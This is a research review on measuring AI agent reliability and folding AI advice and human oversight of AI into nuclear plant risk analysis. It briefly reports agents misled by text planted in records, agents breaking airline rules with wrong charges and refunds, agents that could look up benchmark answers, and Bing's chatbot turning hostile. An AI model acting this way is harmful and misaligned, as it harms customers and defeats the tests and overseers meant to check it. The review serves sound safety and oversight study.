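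- a message from an acquaintance that contradicts what the user asked for
- text planted in a record, telling whoever reads it to do something else
- a request to change something in an app the task does not involve
- a failed write, meaning an error that does not reveal whether the agent's change took effect, so that repeating it blindly could send a payment twice

The table converts some of their pass rates into failure rates. The factor in brackets is the ratio to the clean version.

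| Model | Clean | Failed write | Contradicting message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.4% | 3.8% (1.1) | 54.4% (16) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.2% | 9.0% (1.0) | 33.3% (3.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 20.9% (2.8) | 67.2% (9.0) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.6% | 23.3% (3.1) | 75.1% (9.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.9% | 35.6% (2.1) | 59.8% (3.5) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 61.7% (1.5) | 60.6% (1.5) |

No single multiplier for "tool fault" would fit these models. The multiplier for the message varies even more, partly because a model that already fails 41% of the time cannot fail sixteen times as often. This limit doesn't fully explain the variation, since the message multiplies the odds of failure by 34 for Fable and by 2.2 for DeepSeek. Lia and Dipta found that the message hurt stronger models' performance more, and that stronger models were more likely to come across the planted hazards.

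Failure rates also depend on the details of a condition. With planted text in an email, models failed 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise do, compared with 24.3% when the text came in a text message.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) tested 14 models under a milder kind of fault, in which services returned temporary errors such as timeouts. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three runs stayed about the same, but the share it solved in all three runs fell by up to 24 percentage points. Risk analysts need to measure how consistently a model succeeds, because an agent gets only one attempt in an accident.

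**Wording and format.** *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images. Compared with lowercase letters, labeling the answers with capital letters raised accuracy by 6 points, and labeling them with numbers raised it by 5. No list of human PSFs includes anything like this, so an analyst starting from one would not test it.

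**Length of input.** *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) compared five models on problems of different lengths. Failures rose with the logarithm of prompt length (slope 0.118, standard error 0.037). The slopes varied between models with an estimated standard deviation of 0.08 (variance 0.006), two thirds of the average slope, although the paper describes them as nearly parallel. The longer problems may also have been harder, so isolating the effect of length would require padding the same problem with extra text.

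**Conversation turns.** Laban and colleagues (2025), as described in *SeDT* (2026), found that models did worse when a request arrived in pieces over several turns than when it arrived complete in one message. The cause is probably missing information, which HRA already treats as a performance shaping factor for people, rather than the number of turns. In *Claw-Eval*, conversation length had almost no correlation with success (0.07), while the quality of the model's questions had a strong one (0.87), though the second figure may be inflated because the scoring rules also rewarded good questions. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and reduces the drop by having another model rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions.

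**Task length.** GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and working with files, has three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that all 15 models it tested did worse at the harder levels, but the levels don't separate length from difficulty. Errors also lengthen runs. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. It is safer to count the steps a task requires and estimate an error rate per step, allowing for dependence between steps. Applying a multiplier for length as well would count length twice.

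Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. When Ye and colleagues raised it from low to high, the share of everyday office tasks solved in all three attempts rose by 23.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by at most 3.7 for GPT-5.4. The closest factor in human reliability analysis is available time, for which SPAR-H gives every crew the same multiplier.

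### Four dimensions of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which a Princeton group first released in February 2026, measures several of these conditions together. The group borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and defined twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the group measured it |
|---|---|---|
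| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | Five runs per task, comparing outcomes, the mix of actions, their order, and cost |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives a change in conditions | Accuracy with tool faults, reformatted data or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
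| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | A language model reads the record of the run and grades each violation |

For a task that succeeds in a share p of its runs, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. Predictability is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Safety is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. The overall score averages only the other three dimensions, because including safety in the average could hide a rare catastrophe.

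Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from March 2024 to May 2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% across the models, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on GAIA.

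Recent models' average confidence is closer to their actual accuracy, but on GAIA their confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Outcome consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke the airline's rules less often, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the scale, which gives a fairly high reliability score even to agents that fail most tasks. The agent with the lowest reliability, 0.69, answered only 17% of tasks correctly. The gap is smaller, but still present, when both measures are compared by their distance from a perfect score. The best agent's reliability shortfall (0.13) is 58% smaller than the lowest-scoring agent's (0.31), and its failure rate (25%) is 70% smaller (down from 83%). The finding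 about consistency is firmer, because an agent with 17% accuracy and one with 75% accuracy have almost the same outcome consistency, 0.80 and 0.83.

The robustness scores are also hard to use as PSFs because they compare success rates, not failure rates. For an agent with 80% accuracy, a score of 0.97 means that failures rise from 20% to about 22%, which is a PSF of 1.1. For an agent with 99% accuracy, the same score means that failures rise from 1% to about 4%, which is a PSF of 4.

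The Princeton group found that tool faults did little harm, which seems to conflict with Lia and Dipta's results. The difference probably comes from the faults. The Princeton test made 20% of tool calls fail, but in its published pseudocode the testing software retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so errors should reach the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. Lia and Dipta's fault was rarer in use but harder to handle, because the agent had to find out what had already happened.

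The models did differ in their robustness to rewording, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. The group had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction the way a hurried user might type it, with abbreviations and small mistakes.

Newer models follow the same pattern. When the group added releases from 2026, accuracy jumped, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.89 and an accuracy of 79.5% on the airline tasks, and a reliability of 0.79 on GAIA. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a reliability of 0.70 and an accuracy of 20.5% for that 2024 model on the airline tasks. Lia and Dipta's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are similar. The share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts was higher than the share it solved every time, by 9 points in the clean version and by 27 points with all the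 hazards present.

Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory: whether the agent's actions can be undone and whether people can control the agent. In HRA, the first would count as recovery.

### Estimating a factor

Suppose an analyst wants PSFs for two conditions, long input and vague instructions, and runs 1,000 different tasks under each of the four combinations. (The numbers are invented.)

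| Input | Instructions | Failures in 1,000 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Clear | 20 | 2% |
| Long | Clear | 60 | 6% |
| Short | Vague | 50 | 5% |
| Long | Vague | 300 | 30% |

Long input multiplies the failure rate by 3, and vague instructions multiply it by 2.5. For the two together, SPAR-H's basic formula would predict 0.02 × 3 × 2.5 = 15%, and IDHEAS-ECA's addition rule would predict 9%. The observed rate is 30%, so the conditions interact, meaning that one makes the other worse. For example, a model might handle a vague request about one document but not about fifty.

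A logistic regression can estimate the separate effects and the interaction at once. Like SPAR-H's correction formula, it works with the odds of failure:

log odds of failure = b₀ + b₁ × long + b₂ × vague + b₃ × long × vague

"Long" and "vague" are 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it is absent, so the last term applies only when both are present. The coefficients are b₀ = −3.89, b₁ = 1.14, b₂ = 0.95 and b₃ = 0.96. Without the last term, the formula gives a 14% failure rate for the combination. The last term multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.96, or about 2.6, beyond what the two conditions do separately.

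With 1,000 runs in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for that 2.6 is 1.4 to 4.8. With 200 runs and the same rates, it would be 0.7 to 10, too wide to tell whether the conditions interact. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of failures under good conditions, so extra runs are most useful there.

Here too, repeating a task gives less information than adding a new one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between tasks explained 78% of the variation in Sonnet's scores. If the same proportion applied here, running 100 tasks ten times each would give only about as much information on the overall failure rate as 125 independent runs. Comparisons between conditions are less affected because each task is run under all of them. Analysts can account for the repeated tasks in both kinds of estimate with a mixed-effects regression, which gives each task its own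 baseline. They also need to run each task more than once under each combination of conditions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proves that with a single observation per combination, the most complex interaction cannot be separated from random noise.

### Adding, multiplying or neither

Researchers have now run experiments on AI models that vary several conditions at once, as the NRC's reviewers wanted done with people. No single rule fits the results. The next table applies three rules to the average failure rates in Lia and Dipta's test, starting from 30.5% in the clean version.

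| Rule | Predicted failure rate with all the hazards |
|---|---|
| Multiply the failure rates | 164% |
| Add the increases | 98% |
| Multiply the odds | 88% |
| Observed | 69% |

All three rules overestimate the failure rate under combined hazards, probably because different hazards often make the same tasks fail. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate was 44% with the full set of hazards, compared with 54% with the contradicting message alone. But 18.9% of the failures that the graders flagged in the combined runs appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs, so testing each hazard separately would have missed them.

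Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, found the opposite kind of interaction in older models. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three assigned roles and three degrees of urgency. In the GPT-4o family, combining the three conditions cut the share of problems solved by 3 to 12 percentage points more than their separate effects would predict. The largest extra drop was 12.2 points, or 20 of the 164 problems, for GPT-4o-mini with a structured output format, an expert role and a moderate appeal to be careful. This figure is probably somewhat exaggerated because it is the largest of 40 estimates, so the pattern across the family is better evidence.

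The newer GPT-4.1 models did not show the effect. The reasoning model o3-mini did better with a structured format, not worse.

### Factors that expire

AI factors can change with each release. For a failed write, the factor was 2.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.0 for its later GPT-6 Astra. For the contradicting message, it fell from 9.0 to 3.6. Astra had only one attempt per task, but the differences are too large for that to explain them.

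Developers can also deliberately reduce a factor's effect. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training five small open models on their own answers to complete requests closed most of the performance gap between complete and incomplete requests. But a new release can also introduce weaknesses, so an analyst cannot assume that a factor estimated on an older model is a safe upper limit for the new one.

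The analyst can test for such changes by adding two terms to the regression, one for the model version and one for the version combined with each condition. If the second term is close to zero, the old factor still holds, and the analyst needs to update only the base rate. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar term to compare models with people on questions about "if" sentences. The two groups did about equally well on the baseline questions, but the harder version cut the models' odds of a right answer about 24 times more than it cut the people's, so a factor from human data would have been badly wrong for these models.

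### What carries over from human factors

The clearest advantage of AI components is the amount of evidence available. Lia and Dipta's experiment has eight times as many runs as the 25,000 data points that SACADA had collected from training simulators by 2018, and its designers chose every condition. Analysts can also observe the conditions directly. *NuHF Claw* (2026) argues that SPAR-H's fixed multipliers cannot track changes in an operator's workload and stress. An agent's log records its input length and number of tool errors at every step, so analysts could update its estimated failure rate during the task.

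Some human factors have only loose counterparts in AI models. The closest counterpart to fatigue is that a model's behavior can deteriorate during a long session. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones turned hostile or strange. Unlike a tired operator, a model recovers at once when someone starts a new session. For stress, Jadhav and colleagues used a prompt about a production outage that threatened someone's job. Such a prompt may change a model's output, but the THERP multipliers for a frightened crew don't show by how much.

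The factors are reliable only if the tests behind them are sound. The Princeton group used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. An agent that looks up the answer will seem robust to almost any condition. The group found three ways its agents could reach the GAIA answers, including copies online, and blocked them before the final version.

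Tests also include hazards far more often than users encounter them. ATHEANA's formula corrects for this by weighting each context by its probability. If one real task in 50 contained a contradicting message and the rest were clean, Fable's failure rate would be 0.98 × 3.4% + 0.02 × 54.4% = 4.4%. The true frequency of such messages has to come from records of actual use, which few developers publish.

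Analysts can therefore keep HRA's steps, but should replace its multipliers with ratios measured on the model they are assessing. Combinations of conditions that are likely in use need their own tests, which is practical for a modest number of conditions. At ten minutes a run, the four-cell experiment with 1,000 runs per cell would take 28 days with one copy of the agent, or about seven hours with 100 copies, so a plant could repeat it for each new version before deploying it.

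## AI advice and automation in plant risk models (2020 to 2026)

A plant's risk analyst needs more than an AI model's failure rate, because in most uses so far a person reads the output and decides what to do. Most of the 94 US reactors had adopted some form of AI by October 2026, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Plants use language models to search records and help with paperwork, and keep them away from operations.

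One of these tools is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the startup Atomic Canyon developed with EPRI and other industry groups. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that it answers questions using regulations and industry guidance and searches records of past events. Plants, including those of Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, tried it for six months before its August 2026 launch. At Southern Nuclear, more than 850 employees use Microsoft's Copilot, and maintenance managers use it to write up performance data, according to the company's own account (Burkett, in *AI at work*).

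Searching and advising are hard to separate. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists decision support among the pilot's aims, and a troubleshooting assistant is in development. Bye sees no regulatory concern when engineers search event records at their desks, but he would hold the same system to the standards for control room equipment if it advised operators during an event.

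### Where each use enters the model

Bye classifies systems by whether they belong to the control loop, the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Three of the uses he describes are inside the loop (a confined controller, alarm filtering, and advice on diagnosis or procedures), and maintenance analysis is outside it.

**A confined controller**, like the one that learned to keep a chemical tank at the right level, appears in a PRA as a piece of equipment. The analyst also needs an HFE for the crew's failure to take over when the controller fails. Suppose an old controller fails once a year, and its well-practiced crew fails to take over 1 time in 100. A learned replacement fails once in ten years, but the crew is out of practice and fails 1 time in 10. (All the numbers in these examples are illustrative.) Either way, the emergency systems have to act about once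 a century, so the more reliable controller does not reduce how often the plant needs them.

Bye doubts that the nuclear industry is ready for AI in the emergency systems themselves, since it has been wary even of ordinary digital ones. Outside those systems, engineers at Purdue University recently ran the first US experiment in adjusting a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, according to Patel (2026) in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*.

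The 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shows how badly a takeover from automation can go, although the software was conventional. The software pushed the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX down whenever a sensor showed the aircraft pitched too steeply. It used only the left sensor, which failed and read 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The pilots cut the power to the system but could not turn the manual wheel at that speed. When they switched the power back on, the software pushed the nose down again.

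Jafarli and Al-Douri analyzed the crash with an HRA method and identified 13 ways the crew failed or could have failed, 9 of them in carrying out actions. They assigned probabilities only to the crew, so their analysis cannot show how much of the risk came from relying on one sensor. They want future work to define failure modes for AI systems and combine them with HRA.

**Alarm filtering** shortens the list of alarms the crew has to read. With ten alarms sounding, the THERP handbook gives a 0.05 chance of missing any one of them. Suppose a filter cuts the list to three, and the crew then misses the important one only 1 time in 1,000. If the filter wrongly hides that alarm 1% of the time, the total chance of missing it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011, about a fifth of the chance without the filter. The filter lowers the chance of a miss as long as it hides the alarm less than about 4.9% of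 the time. That rate has to hold in unusual accidents, where operators depend on the alarms most and the filter has had the fewest examples to learn from. Bye suggests that operators use such a filter in addition to reading the alarms themselves, which would give them a chance to find what it missed.

**Maintenance analysis** can leave a hidden fault that matters months later. A standby pump that develops a hidden fault at a rate of λ per year, with a test every T years, is out of order for an average share of the time of about

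λ × T / 2

With 0.12 faults a year and a monthly test, the backup pump has an undetected fault for a 0.005 share of the time on average. This matches its failure probability in the opening example, where the plant loses its main pump once in ten years. If a model predicts that the backup pump is in good health and the plant moves to a yearly test, the share rises to 0.06. The frequency of losing cooling then rises from once in 400 years to 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.06) = 0.0079 per year, or once in 127 years, even though the control room crew does nothing differently.

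The effect is worse if the same model plans the maintenance of both pumps. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, simulated 40 years of wear and repair on a pair of emergency diesel generators, without AI advice. The uncertainty about how often both would fail together came mostly from the chance of an imperfect repair, and far less from the physics of the cracks. A blind spot in a model that plans maintenance for both machines would be another shared cause of failure. Bye expects this kind of use to be easier for people to oversee, because engineers have time to check the output before anyone acts on it.

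### The event tree for advice

Plants do not yet let language models advise operators during an accident, but researchers are building tools for this, such as the monitoring assistant AROMA-GPT from Texas A&M University (2026). AI advice adds two branch points to an event tree, one for whether the recommendation is correct and one for whether the operator follows or overrides it, according to *Human Reliability Analysis*, an online summary of how three HRA methods would handle AI assistance.

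Suppose an unaided crew chooses the wrong response 5% of the time, and an AI adviser is also wrong 5% of the time. The crew follows wrong advice 60% of the time and overrides correct advice 2% of the time.

| Advice | Crew | Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows | Success | 0.95 × 0.98 | 0.931 |
| Correct | Overrides | Failure | 0.95 × 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Wrong | Follows | Failure | 0.05 × 0.60 | 0.030 |
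| Wrong | Overrides | Success | 0.05 × 0.40 | 0.020 |

The HEP is 0.019 + 0.030 = 4.9%, which is no real improvement on the unaided crew. In general,

HEP = w × f + (1 − w) × o

where w is the probability that the advice is wrong, f the probability that the crew follows wrong advice, and o the probability that it overrides correct advice.

| Change to the example | HEP |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
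| The crew follows wrong advice 30% of the time | 3.4% |
| The advice is wrong 2.5% of the time | 3.5% |
| The crew never overrides correct advice | 3.0% |
| The advice is never wrong | 2.0% |
| The crew follows all advice | 5.0% |

Teaching the crew to catch more of the wrong advice therefore helps about as much here as halving the adviser's error rate.

The tree assumes that a crew that rejects wrong advice always responds correctly, which makes the HEP too low. If half of those crews failed anyway, the HEP would be 5.9%. The tree also counts every crew that overrides correct advice as a failure, which pushes the HEP up, because some of those crews will find a different response that also works or notice the mistake in time.

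The larger problem is that w and f probably rise together. Suppose a gauge is faulty in 10% of cases, and both the adviser and the crew rely on it. The adviser is wrong 32% of the time in those cases and 2% of the time in the others, which still averages 5%. The crew follows wrong advice 90% of the time when the gauge seems to confirm it and 20% of the time otherwise. The total is then

0.1 × 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.019 = 5.1%

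An analyst who had measured f only with working gauges would have used 20% throughout and reported 2.9%. ATHEANA's search for misleading contexts suits this problem, and the online summary proposes extending it to situations where the recommendation makes a wrong action look right.

Advice also affects how long a crew needs. In the feed-and-bleed analysis with IDHEAS-ECA, a crew with 20 minutes available ran out of time with probability 0.015 if it typically needed 8 minutes and 0.0005 if it needed 5. An adviser that saved those three minutes would nearly remove that part of the HEP. But if checking the advice raised the typical time to 10 minutes, the probability would be 0.05, so checking can increase the HEP overall even though it lowers f.

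### Can existing methods supply the numbers?

Skogstad and colleagues doubt that HRA can account for AI without changes, partly because each method has a fixed list of tasks and conditions, and none has an entry for an AI adviser. They suggest using existing factors for now. SPAR-H's factor for displays and controls already covers the adequacy of software, and an analyst could also count AI under complexity or training. But they warn that nobody set the values for these factors with AI in mind.

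A calculation with SPAR-H bears this out. Good displays multiply the diagnosis HEP of 0.01 by 0.5, and misleading ones by 50. If an analyst counts correct advice as a good display and wrong advice as a misleading one, an adviser that is right 95% of the time gives

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.030

which is three times the HEP of a crew with ordinary displays. The result comes almost entirely from the factor of 50, which contains no information about how people treat advice.

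Skogstad and colleagues also worry that operators who come to rely on a system may lose skill, confidence and attention, and eventually stop making the decisions they are supposed to make. Because this happens gradually, an HEP that was right when the system was installed could be far too low two years later. Automation can also add work. They cite the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger, who complained that a late runway change means resetting several systems, when a skilled pilot could work out the change faster without them.

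Their remaining concern is indirect effects, such as smaller crews, lower professional status, and training that has to keep up with a changing system. Static HRA methods may miss these effects, and they see AI as a possible reason to move to methods that simulate how a situation develops.

Bye is less worried about the methods, because most of them already start from the person's task, whatever the technology. But he shares the worry about skills, and asks whether someone who has only monitored a system can step in, and whether people can oversee a system they don't understand.

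The event tree supports Bye on structure, because "the crew fails to reject wrong advice" is an HFE whose cues, time pressure and training an analyst can describe in the usual way. No method has a table for f, however, which supports Skogstad and colleagues on the numbers. It is unsettled whether f depends on the technology. A crew may learn which situations a conventional diagnosis program gets wrong and distrust it there. If a language model's mistakes are harder to anticipate and its explanations more fluent, the same crew could follow its wrong advice more often. Researchers could test this by giving crews the same wrong recommendation from each kind of system.

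Proposals to extend the methods are at an early stage. The online summary favors IDHEAS-ECA, arguing that its teamwork function extends naturally to people working with AI. But that function covers coordination between separate teams, so an AI adviser in the same control room may not fit.

Bui and colleagues want to add trust in AI and AI transparency to IDHEAS-ECA as weighted PSFs. A single weight for trust is a problem because, as the tree shows, trust reduces errors when the advice is correct and increases them when it is wrong. The next table compares the crew in the example with a more trusting one, which follows wrong advice 90% of the time and overrides correct advice 0.5% of the time.

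| Advice is wrong | HEP, crew in the example | HEP, more trusting crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 5% of the time | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 10% of the time | 7.8% | 9.5% |

The same rise in trust nearly halves the HEP when the adviser is good and raises it by a fifth when the adviser is poor. A weight measured with one adviser would therefore be wrong for another, so analysts would do better to estimate f and o separately.

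### What experiments have to measure

Few experiments address these quantities directly. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a test of a system that helps identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. Average times and error counts from such a test show whether a tool helps overall, but estimating f also requires giving participants wrong advice and counting separately how often they accept it. Students may also differ from licensed operators, who made fewer errors than students in the Korean simulator comparisons.

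Bui and colleagues have designed an experiment on a full reactor simulator to measure error rates at different levels of trust and transparency, but the results were not yet available in July 2026. According to the online summary, whose own figures are all illustrative, there were no known data from evaluations of AI in nuclear work as of April 2026.

Even a good experiment would probably have too few crews to estimate f precisely. Suppose 14 crews, as many as in the Halden study, each receive one piece of wrong advice and 8 follow it. The 95% confidence interval for f runs from 0.29 to 0.82, which puts the HEP in the example anywhere from 3.3% to 6.0%. That range is too wide to show whether the adviser helped or did harm. Researchers could give each crew wrong advice many times, but crews that often see the adviser fail will stop believing it, and the measured f will be too low for a system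 that is usually right.

### What regulators have done

The NRC reviewed its rules for AI from June 2023 to October 2024, examining its regulations and more than 500 guides. On a page updated in November 2026, it calls the existing framework "generally sufficient", though some areas need clarification (NRC). The page uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to use it for AI, as NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains.

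The review found possible gaps in 71 guides. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists eight kinds, including guides that assume a person performs an action and guides on training and human factors. The NRC staff group that considered how to respond favored guidance written for particular uses, such as monitoring equipment. Its least preferred options included both new rules and no change. It also preferred not to rely on outside standards, which an NRC official had said were few (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). Dennis acknowledges that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers have trouble judging whether an application is complete.

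Research on human factors has moved faster. In April and May 2026, the NRC issued letters on human factors in remote operation and in autonomous operation of advanced reactors (*Research Information Letters*, 2026). Its new licensing rule for these reactors, Part 53, explicitly includes a human factors requirement, according to ANS's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*.

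In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC published a joint paper that set out principles for AI but no specific regulatory steps. ONR had tried out AI proposals in a regulatory "sandbox" in 2023, where developers and regulators worked through example safety cases together, and had published its own strategy in April 2024.

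Adelard's report for ONR recommends assessing the whole system around an AI component before analyzing the component itself. A plant can then use AI of uncertain reliability if something else limits the harm. If the plant relies on operators for this, Adelard expects them to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognize the AI's faults as they emerge, so the safety case needs evidence of how often they catch them.

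## The reliability of people who oversee AI (2020 to 2026)

A safety case that relies on Adelard's "intelligent supervisors" needs a human error probability for them. The human failure event is a supervisor letting a wrong AI output through. IDHEAS-ECA's functions describe the job well, since the supervisor has to detect that something may be wrong, understand what it is, decide to reject the output, and intervene before it does harm.

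Overseers can fail at each of these points. Some never check because the system raised no alarm, while others check and still defer to the system. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automatic alert, but who did so in a simulator. Researchers call both failures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking.

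### Better AI, worse checking

The probability that an output is wrong and gets through is

P(AI error) × P(overseer misses it, given the error)

The second term is the overseer's conditional miss rate, which is f in the event tree for advice. People tend to miss more errors when errors become rare, so an analyst who measures this rate once may underestimate it after the AI improves. The miss rates below are illustrative.

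| | Earlier AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 outputs | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Share the overseer misses | 20% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 25 |

The better AI makes a quarter as many errors as the earlier one, but the number that reviewers miss falls by less than half because their miss rate is higher. At the old miss rate, that number would have fallen to 10. If the miss rate rose to 80%, the better AI would be no safer than the earlier one.

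Overseers who keep raising false alarms will probably start to flag fewer outputs. Suppose they flag 10% of the correct outputs in addition to the errors they catch. With the earlier AI, 160 of their 1,140 flags are real errors, or about one in seven. With the better AI, 25 of 1,020 are, or about one in 41.

The number of harmful errors also depends on the volume of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI gets more accurate.

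### Rare targets

Evidence that people miss rare targets more often than common ones predates language models and comes partly from radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes several experiments, including one in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average, although the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. The students missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

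A majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did. Majority voting reduces misses only if each voter is right more often than not. Three independent reviewers who each miss 20% would miss 10% by majority vote, while three who each miss 51.1% would miss 52%.

Epping and colleagues then tried a remedy on a medical labeling platform, where a fifth of the real images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells workers whether they labeled them correctly. Raising the share of known images that showed cancerous cells to half led workers to miss fewer cancerous cells in the real images.

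An organization could similarly plant known errors in AI output. Adding 150 to the better AI's 10,000 outputs would bring the error rate back to about 2%. If the miss rate then returned to 20%, 10 real errors would get through instead of 25. This is speculative, since one in five is much higher than one in 200, and the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones.

### How often people miss AI errors

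Developers depend heavily on people to catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately gave people wrong output to measure what they missed.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks on two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect on two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had falsified some of the ratings. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* reports a test with 12 planted errors in AI-assisted writing. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*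 describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

| Source | Overseers | Wrong outputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, hidden defects | 61% |
| *EduPanel* | Experts checking ratings | 56% |
| *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* | 639 students | 46% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% |
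| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Moderately experienced radiologists | 75% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Very experienced radiologists | 55% |

These error rates are far above most of the HEPs in a plant's risk model. The radiologists' figures include some errors unrelated to the AI, because they also got 18% to 20% of mammograms wrong when the suggestion was right. But the AI erred much more often in these tests than a useful product would. The coding agent failed on four of six tasks, and the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, the rates in ordinary use could be even higher.

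In 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden defect survived, the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The sample is small, but the contrast held up after adjusting for task difficulty.

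### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found much lower rates in a military setting. They compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age, surveyed in nine countries in 2022. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

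The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right, so they understate the conditional miss rate. The paper's statistical model estimates that, when the advice was wrong, cadets switched in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%.

Even these figures may be too low. The paper describes an analysis limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count of 1,592 trials for the public is close to the total for all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, about 1,580. The count therefore probably includes people who had already chosen the wrong answer that the advice recommended, and so could not switch to it. The same problem affects the finding that both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of trials, since many of those participants may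 already have been right.

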